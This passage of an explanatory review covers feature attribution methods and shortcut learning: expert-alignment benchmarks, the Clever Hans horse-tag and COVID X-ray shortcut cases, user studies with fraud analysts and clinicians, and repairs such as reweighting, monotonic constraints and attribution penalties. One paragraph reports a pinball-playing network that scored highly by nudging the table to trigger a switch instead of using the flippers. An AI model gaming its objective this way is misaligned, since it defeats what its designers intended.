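Some researchers have tried to quantify agreement with experts. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models' written explanations, but not for attribution scores. The benchmark has seven tasks from medicine, psychology and cosmology, with 100 examples each. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and experts then corrected it. One criterion for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is being over 65.

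Another language model splits each explanation into separate claims and compares them with the criteria. A claim gets 1 if it fully matches a criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 otherwise, and the explanation's score is the average. An explanation that only mentions that the patient is 72 could get a 1, because the average does not penalise leaving criteria out. Havaldar and colleagues measure the range of criteria separately, over a whole dataset.

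T-FIX measures whether an explanation reads like an expert's, which is a form of plausibility. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 0.90 on maps of matter in the universe but only 0.43 on sepsis. Across the tasks, most correlations between alignment and accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that high-performing language models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. These results do not establish that, because a model can use a criterion without mentioning it, or mention one that had no effect on its answer.

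Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use minimal sufficient sets of features instead of text. They look for combinations of symptoms that always accompany a positive diagnosis. A model is aligned on a patient with such a combination if it predicts the disease and every minimal sufficient set includes the combination. The best of three models was aligned on about 14% of these patients in a breast tumour dataset and on more than 94% in a heart disease dataset.

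But the combinations came from the training data, not from doctors, and the breast tumour result shows why that is risky. The signs presented as critical for cancer were few indentations in the outlines of the cell nuclei and a low texture value, which are more typical of benign tumours. The paper's 357 positive cases also match the number of benign tumours in this widely used dataset, so the labels appear to be reversed. A doctor who had written down the expected direction of each feature's effect would probably have noticed.

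### Rules for banks and lenders

Some of these checks also have a regulatory basis in the United States. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that described three parts of validating a bank's model: evaluating whether its design is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Comparing a model's drivers with expert knowledge belongs to the first part, and testing it on a later period belongs to the third.

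The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. A reason that sounds sensible to a loan officer does not meet that standard if it played no part in the model's decision.

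## Do attributions help people catch a faulty model?

Attribution maps have helped researchers find serious faults in image models that had passed ordinary accuracy tests. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.) The paper compares a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognised horses accurately. LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but maps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that the tag was typical of horse photographs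 in this collection.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show directly that the tag affects the output.

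Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its attribution maps did not highlight the flippers, and watching the games showed that this was because the network never used them. Instead, it nudged the table so that the ball kept triggering a high-scoring switch.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance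 on X-rays from a Spanish region. Simpler models lost as much, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

The external test had therefore revealed the problem before anyone looked at a map. The maps suggested what the networks might be using. They often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Some maps highlighted the lungs too, so someone who saw only those might have approved the model.

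DeGrave and colleagues confirmed these suspicions in two ways. They trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs roughly as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The researchers also swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted toward the class the new marker came from, and the shift was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

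They warn that an external test can also miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to the diagnosis in both datasets, a model that relies on it will still appear to work at the new hospital.

In both the horse and X-ray studies, the researchers could see the shortcut in the images they inspected, and they could edit those images and rerun the model. People who receive a finished model often can do neither.

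### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution maps would alert someone to a shortcut they did not already suspect (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. To create the shortcut, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

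They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted signal to images from other classes changed the prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. So they knew which networks relied on the shortcut, unlike in many earlier tests.

They compared maps using structural similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. Their three main measures were:

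- **Known signal:** the similarity between a faulty model's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the similarity between a faulty model's map and a normal model's map when the image has no tag. A high value is bad, because the fault leaves no visible trace.
- **False alarm:** the similarity between a normal model's map of a tagged image and the same ideal map. A high value is bad, because the map suggests a fault that the model does not have.

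The paper has two versions of the false-alarm measure, and this one uses the ideal map. The table shows results for the tag.

| Method and task | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, hands | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad, hands | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients, hands | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation, hands | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
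| Gradient, dogs | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad, dogs | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, dogs | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation, dogs | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the gradient maps from normal models matched the ideal map better than those from faulty models (0.76 compared with 0.71). A bright tag on such a map is therefore almost no help in telling which kind of model produced it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

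The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most methods produced different maps for faulty and normal models, even when the image had no tag. But an engineer who inherits a single model has no normal model to compare it with. Two normal models trained with different random seeds may also produce different maps, so a difference does not necessarily indicate a fault.

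An attribution map cannot highlight a shortcut that is missing from the image. Bacha and George (2025) show this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a network trained to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep but not in the test images, where the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which gave no sign that the missing square was the cause.

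Bacha and George found the cause by looking at the training images instead. For the test image and each training image, their method computes how the network's weights would change to reduce the error on that image, then measures how similar the two changes are. It then computes which pixels of the training image most affect that similarity. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps of those images highlighted the square. This suggests that anyone looking for shortcuts should inspect maps of training images as well as test images. However, Bacha and George had planted the square themselves, so the result does not show that someone who didn't know about it would have noticed it.

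### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants examined dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts.

Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept that someone has illustrated with examples. The table gives the median ratings.

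| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, normal model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who received a warning and saw TCAV results tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is fair if the aim is to get people to reject faulty models, but the maps did have some effect. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the normal one, with or without a warning. Participants who saw no explanation rated faulty models at least as highly as normal ones. The maps seem to have created some doubt, which could be useful if it led to further tests.

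TCAV's result is also less general than it looks, because someone has to think of a suspicious concept and collect examples of it before TCAV can test for it. TCAV is therefore good for checking a suspected shortcut, but not for finding one that nobody has thought of.

### Bright watermarks and what the model learned

The false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' study are consistent with a later watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. In that experiment, the importance of the watermarked area depended mainly on whether the test image had a watermark. Whether watermarks had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in importance.

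When a watermark was present, pixels in that area got about twice the average importance. Their importance was highest in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge detector also highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a part of the image stands out.

They tested whether edges or brightness mattered more by reversing the colour coding, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But with GradientSHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the area's importance. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for two of the three kinds of training data.

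This reversal is unsurprising for methods that multiply by a feature's distance from zero, because a bright watermark is far from zero under the usual coding and close to it under the reversed coding. Part of the apparent general preference for salient features may therefore come from using a black reference. An analyst can check this by repeating the attribution with a white reference or by averaging over several references.

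A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. When lightness stopped being informative, the AUC of a network that relied on it fell from 0.97 to 0.64. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, gave extra importance to altered lightness only for networks trained on data in which lightness was informative, but it did no better than the others on watermarks.

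### What the watermark measure leaves open

Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which hide whether a pixel counts towards a prediction or against it. If half of a watermark's pixels count towards "dog" and half count equally against it, the watermark has no overall effect, yet it can have the same average absolute score as one whose pixels all count towards "dog". Adding up the signed scores would distinguish the two cases.

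The 3% figure may also understate the effect of training, because Clark and colleagues seem to have calculated it from a mixture of images with and without watermarks. In the comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks, the presence of a watermark explained 61–70% of the variation, depending on the method. If the images were mixed in this way, the 2–3% explained by training was about 5–10% of the remaining variation, which is still too little for someone to detect from one map.

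Some high scores for uninformative watermarks may be correct, because a network can use a watermark as a suppressor. The experiment used one type of network and the default settings of each attribution method, so other combinations of network and settings might do better.

The horse study partly answers Clark and colleagues. The source tag was equally visible to both classifiers, but the maps highlighted it for only one, so salience alone cannot explain the result. Editing the images confirmed the difference. But the two classifiers were of very different types. Clark and colleagues compared networks of the same design, which is a harder test and more relevant to someone choosing between two versions of a model.

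### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

On average, every method gave watermarks more importance when they had been informative during training, but the difference was small. A program that compares thousands of maps might therefore detect faults that a person looking at a few would miss.

Lapuschkin and colleagues took this approach with SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few typical examples of each group. They found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that the software added to make each photograph square. Changing the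 padding strongly affected the output, which confirmed the finding.

SpRAy leaves it to a person to decide whether a group is suspicious. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, instead measures whether a model relies on the same regions as a model that predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex:

1. Train two extra models on data in which the attribute is unrelated to the outcome. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the attribute.
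2. Make attribution maps for these two models and for the model under audit.
3. Divide each image into regions, rank them by average importance, and take each region's median rank across the test images.
4. Remove the part of the audited model's ranking that the balanced model's ranking can explain, and do the same for the attribute model. Then calculate the correlation between what remains of the two rankings.

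The last step is necessary because a good disease model and a model that predicts sex might both rely on the middle of the chest. The result is a partial correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models with a strong planted shortcut. In the face training data, for example, nearly all the people with blond hair were women and nearly all the others were men. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation moved towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. OSCAR's results therefore changed with what the models had learned, while those of Clark and colleagues' single-image measure mostly did not.

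A simpler audit would check whether someone can predict a person's sex from a network's internal values. That test was much less informative, because a network can contain information about sex without using it to predict hair colour. For one network design on the face images, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.98 for the model with the shortcut and 0.97 for the balanced model.

OSCAR's statistical test probably overstates the significance of its results. It shuffles the regions at random, as if they were independent, but most of the results came from Grad-CAM, whose maps are so coarse that neighbouring regions often share the same information.

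A larger limitation is that OSCAR requires the auditor to name the attribute and label the images with it. An auditor who has those labels can already detect a problem by comparing accuracy between subgroups. OSCAR also shows where the model finds the shortcut, which is useful when people cannot see it. In chest X-rays, for instance, the researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may reveal a patient's sex.

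A single average for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same comparison to each image and groups images with similar results. In one group of faces, the model was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. Across five datasets, the researchers used these groups to choose the riskiest 20% of new images, which contained well over 20% of the errors.

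But an auditor with labels for sex and hair colour could find many of these errors by checking the results for blond men directly. The evidence that the highlighted shortcut regions matter is also mixed. In nine of ten combinations of dataset and network, covering the regions linked to the real task reduced accuracy more than covering random regions did. Covering the shortcut regions had weaker effects and did not consistently reduce the accuracy gap between subgroups.

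Researchers can test for shortcuts directly, without attribution maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether their outputs separate positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays. Sharpness and contrast each separated the two classes in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test shows which shortcuts a dataset offers, but not whether a particular model uses them.

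### Fraud analysts: more confidence, no more accuracy

Most people who see attribution scores at work are deciding whether to accept a model's prediction for one case, not auditing the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied such decisions with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 reviews of cases from four public datasets and a set of real financial transactions.

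In each review, the participant saw the model's risk score and decided whether the case was risky. In some reviews they also saw a bar chart of Shapley scores and a written list of reasons based on those scores. Each chart used one of eight definitions of an absent feature, and the participants did not know which. After each decision, they rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing.

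The table gives odds ratios, which are above 1 if an outcome became more likely. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| How absent features get their values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
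| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Similar cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Rows chosen by the model's output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight definitions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Three of them raised the odds of higher confidence by about half or more: the average value, conditional absence, and similar cases with a different prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a warning of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

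The study does not rule out an effect of explanations on accuracy. For the definition with the highest accuracy, the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 1.74 for the odds ratio. If analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they would be right between 76% and 87% of the time with one. The study also tested ordinary models, with no planted fault for the analysts to find.

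Other results from the same analysis suggest that participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their decisions were right. As the error in the model's score increased, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but the odds of reporting higher confidence fell by only 20%. When the model's uncertainty increased, accuracy barely changed, but the odds of higher confidence fell by 56%. Participants seem to have based their confidence partly on the model's apparent certainty, so a model that is wrong but shows little uncertainty would be especially dangerous in this setting.

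Standard measures of explanation quality did not identify the explanations that people found clear. The zero reference did best on a deletion test, and choosing rows by the model's output did best on an insertion test, but these two had the lowest clarity ratings. Explanations that concentrated on a few features did not increase confidence either, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. Deletion and insertion tests can still be useful, because they are meant to measure faithfulness rather than clarity.

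### Doctors and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that tested faulty models with doctors and other clinicians. According to the paper, regulators had recommended explanations as a way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, but nobody had established that they worked. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states read descriptions of patients and made diagnoses. Each saw six AI predictions and was randomly assigned to see them with or without image-based explanations.

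*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm caused by a deliberately biased model. Diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with that model than without AI. With a standard model and explanations, it was 4.4 points higher than without AI.

The explanations did contain signs that the model was faulty. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had this information on the screen but did not use it well enough to recover from the model's errors, whereas in the watermark experiment the maps themselves were uninformative.

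One possible reason is that clinicians see one patient at a time. A highlighted bone could look like a harmless oddity in one case, and only comparing many cases would show that the model treats older patients differently. Clinicians may also have assumed that someone had already checked the model. The trial's results do not distinguish between these explanations, but they suggest that a hospital should check a model for bias across many patients before giving it to clinicians.

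### When explanations did help

Some studies have found that explanations improve decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that they made participants more accurate, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that persuades people to follow the advice will look helpful, even if it would be just as persuasive when the advice was wrong. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing incorrect advice too.

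In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians did better with the standard model and worse with the biased one. The gain of 4.4 points compares AI plus explanations with no AI, so it does not measure how much the explanations contributed.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study that separated the effect of a model's predictions from the effect of attribution maps. Each of 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps. The second increase was not statistically significant and amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. Even this may overstate the benefit of the maps, because the surgeons had already read each scan twice before seeing them.

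The same review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 participants saw explanations from LIME, LRP, or a method that alters an image until the prediction changes. The altered images scored highest for understanding, satisfaction and trust. They are closer to the direct tests that confirmed the horse and X-ray shortcuts, because they show a change that affects the output. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust helps only if people also get better at recognising when the model is wrong.

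## Correcting a model that relies on the wrong features

After a direct test confirms that a model relies on a feature it should not, the most direct repair is to change the training data so that it no longer contains the wrong pattern. Repairs that change the training procedure or the type of model are harder to verify.

### Changing the data

If the fault is a leak, the team should remove the leaking column, even though measured accuracy will fall. To check the repair, they can rebuild some old cases using the records as they stood at the time of the decision, and run the new model on those.

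A shortcut in the input, such as a watermark, can stay there if it stops predicting the label. Most earlier work does this by reweighting the training cases, according to *Shortcut Invariance* (2025). Suppose 80 of 100 dog photographs have a watermark, but only 20 of 100 cat photographs do. Giving each watermarked dog a weight of 0.625 and each plain dog a weight of 2.5, and swapping the weights for cats, makes the watermark equally common in both classes. However, 20 photographs in each class now carry half of that class's weight, so its 100 photographs give about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot help if every dog photograph has a watermark.

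Randomising the artefact does not depend on such rare cases. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tried a broad version of this on chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.70. Shuffling the pixels near the edges of the training images raised it to 0.77.

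In a second task, they shuffled everything outside the boxes that marked signs of pneumonia. On data with no shortcut, this lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, no better than guessing. This was probably because the network never saw an unshuffled image in training. Randomising only the artefact is safer, for example by adding hospital tags to X-rays at random. The repair has worked if accuracy holds on images where the artefact is absent or its link to the label is reversed, and if adding the artefact no longer changes the predictions.

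No such change would have repaired the pneumonia model, because reweighting cannot show what happens to patients with asthma who go without intensive care.

### Dropping the feature

Dropping a feature and retraining guarantees that the model no longer reads that column, but the model may recover the same information from correlated features. Suppose a bank's past decisions favoured men, so that the score it gave each applicant was

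score = hours + 0.5 × sex

Sex is coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers. Hours worked has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with sex. A linear model trained on both columns learns hours + 0.5 × sex. Retrained without sex, it learns 1.3 × hours, because the coefficient on hours rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to account for the part of sex's effect that hours can predict.

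| Model | Average gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Hours and sex | 2.20 |
| Sex dropped, model retrained | 1.56 |
| Trained on both, then sex set to 0 for everyone | 1.20 |

The difference in hours accounts for 1.20 of the gap. Retraining without the sex column leaves 0.36 of the extra 1.00 that came from sex, which is the square of the correlation between sex and hours. The third model removes all of the extra 1.00, because keeping the column during training stops hours from absorbing its effect. This works cleanly only if the model doesn't combine sex with other features. The law may also forbid a lender from using the column at all.

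An auditor who is allowed to use the column can still fit the third model as a test. If the retrained model has a clearly larger gap, another feature has probably become a proxy. Image networks have a similar problem. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) warn in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that suppressing one of several shortcuts can increase a network's reliance on the others.

### Imposing a known direction

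When experts know the direction of a feature's effect, they can build it into the model. The main libraries for boosted trees accept monotonic constraints, such as "predicted risk must never rise with income". The software rejects any split on income if the higher-income branch would predict a higher risk. It also limits the values of later leaves so that further splits cannot reverse this order. Because each tree satisfies the constraint, the sum of the trees does too.

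For every possible applicant, the model is guaranteed never to predict a higher risk when income rises and the other inputs stay fixed. This guarantee also makes the sign of a score easier to interpret. When Shapley scores are computed against a single fixed reference, an income above the reference income cannot count towards default.

The constraint does not guarantee the size of the effect. If it contradicts the data, the prediction usually does not change with the feature. For example, if asthma were never allowed to lower the pneumonia model's predicted risk of death, it would probably have no effect on that risk instead of raising it. The model could then use related features, such as wheezing, as proxies for asthma.

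Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the percentage fall in AUC when the constraints are added, on five credit datasets with three libraries. The figures are averages over the libraries, except in the last column, which gives the fall for XGBoost alone when the opposite directions are deliberately imposed.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC lost | AUC lost, directions reversed |
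|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

AUC measures only how well a model orders the cases. On the Polish data, the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, got 12.9% worse. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for so few cases. Some of the assumed directions may also be wrong for these companies, since reversing them hurt performance only about 1.6 times as much as imposing them (last column).

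Plotting response curves for a sample of cases checks that the software applied the constraints properly, and would catch a feature coded in reverse. Refitting with the opposite directions tests whether the experts' beliefs fit the data. That test doesn't help when the constraint is meant to override the data, as with asthma. The team then needs cases from a place where the misleading pattern does not hold.

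### Penalising the scores

For images and text, there is rarely a direction to impose, but a person can often mark the parts that should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add those marks to the quantity that training minimises:

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over cases, k over classes and d over features. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant for case n, and 0 otherwise. This term therefore grows with the model's slopes on irrelevant features. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small.

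Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data can fail because those data usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

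With two classes, the penalty is zero when the model gives each class a probability of ½, however strongly it relies on the marked feature. This is because the slope of the sum of the two log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log odds, where p is the probability of one class.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, generalise the idea. An attribution prior is any differentiable penalty on the scores, so it can express knowledge about how features relate without marking any as irrelevant. For data on gene activity, they used

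Σ over i, j of Wᵢⱼ ( φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ )²

where φ̄ᵢ is the mean absolute score of gene i and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the known link between genes i and j. Related genes then tend to get similar scores. They computed the scores with expected gradients, which needs only one extra gradient calculation per training step.

This prior improved predictions of how leukaemia patients respond to drugs. It gave no improvement when the gene network was randomly rewired, which suggests that the gain came from the biological knowledge in the network. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not improve predictions significantly. Another prior, which penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, made an image network more resistant to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 93% to 85%.

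### When the scores improve and the fault remains

A network can satisfy a penalty on the scores while still relying on the shortcut. Let s be 0 if an X-ray has no hospital tag and 1 if it has one, and suppose the tag's effect on the output is 3s² − 2s³. Adding the tag raises the output by 1, but the slope, 6s − 6s², is zero at both values, so a gradient penalty on s is also zero.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found this behaviour in a small trained network. Its output was insensitive to the irrelevant feature at the training points but varied with it elsewhere. Forcing the whole network to be very smooth fixed this, but can also lower accuracy. Heo and colleagues instead propose changing the irrelevant features during training and penalising the largest resulting error. When there are many irrelevant features, the worst change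 is harder to find and the method works less well, so they combine it with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

Ghitu and colleagues instead search for the steepest slope near each training case. Their penalty is

λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

where m marks the irrelevant features, ξ is a change to them and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. In the hospital-tag example, a search that reaches s = ½ finds a slope of 1.5. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the method has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes, Adv-R4 follows gradients towards a bad one, and Cert-R4 calculates an upper limit on the slope.

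The table shows accuracy on whichever group of test images each model handled worst.

| Dataset | No penalty | Ross and colleagues | Ross plus Heo | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22% | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| Skin images with coloured squares | 48% | 68% | 70% | 78% |
| Skin cancer photographs | 52% | 63% | 71% | 72% |
| Plant leaves | 53% | 65% | 76% | 82% |

On the skin cancer photographs, Rand-R4 did even better, at 78%. For film reviews, the researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted either word at random in the test reviews. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% without a penalty, 65% with Ross and colleagues' penalty and 83% with Adv-R4. The quality of the marks mattered more than their number. Marks that were too large were the most harmful, because they also covered useful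 features.

The tests with planted squares and words are convincing because the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The skin cancer test is weaker because coloured patches appear only on harmless lesions in that dataset, so no test image shows what the model does when a patch lies beside a cancer. Pasting patches onto photographs of cancers would test this.

Viviano and colleagues show why attribution scores are not enough. In their pneumonia task, 90% of the positive training X-rays came from one camera view, and the link between view and diagnosis was reversed in testing. GradMask penalises gradients outside the marked region. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal values for the original image and for a copy with a shuffled background. Overlap between the attribution map and the marked region is their shared area divided by their combined area.

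| Training method | AUC, link reversed | Overlap | AUC, no link in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled background | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

GradMask had the best maps but could not tell sick patients from healthy ones. It did have some effect, since the ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means that network was relying on the camera view, which led it to the wrong answer. ActDiff had the best AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than those of the network with no repair. Choosing the network with the best maps would therefore mean choosing GradMask over ActDiff, which was better at identifying sick patients.

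Even these results may overstate how well the repairs work, because the researchers tuned each method on images with the reversed link, which an engineer with an undiscovered shortcut would not have. Anyone who trains with an attribution penalty should judge it by accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, and keep some of that data out of the tuning.

### Using an interpretable model from the start

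Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. According to Koklev, she reasoned that explanations of a black box can mislead and that interpretable models can often match its accuracy. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also reports that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets.

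Such models are also easier to repair. In an additive model like the later pneumonia model, the hospital could set the asthma term to zero, or to a value doctors choose, and keep the other curves fixed so that they don't shift to compensate. The terms for related illnesses may still reflect part of the pattern.

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models performed only slightly worse than ensembles. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. That paper treats the difference as a real loss and favours keeping the black box and explaining it.

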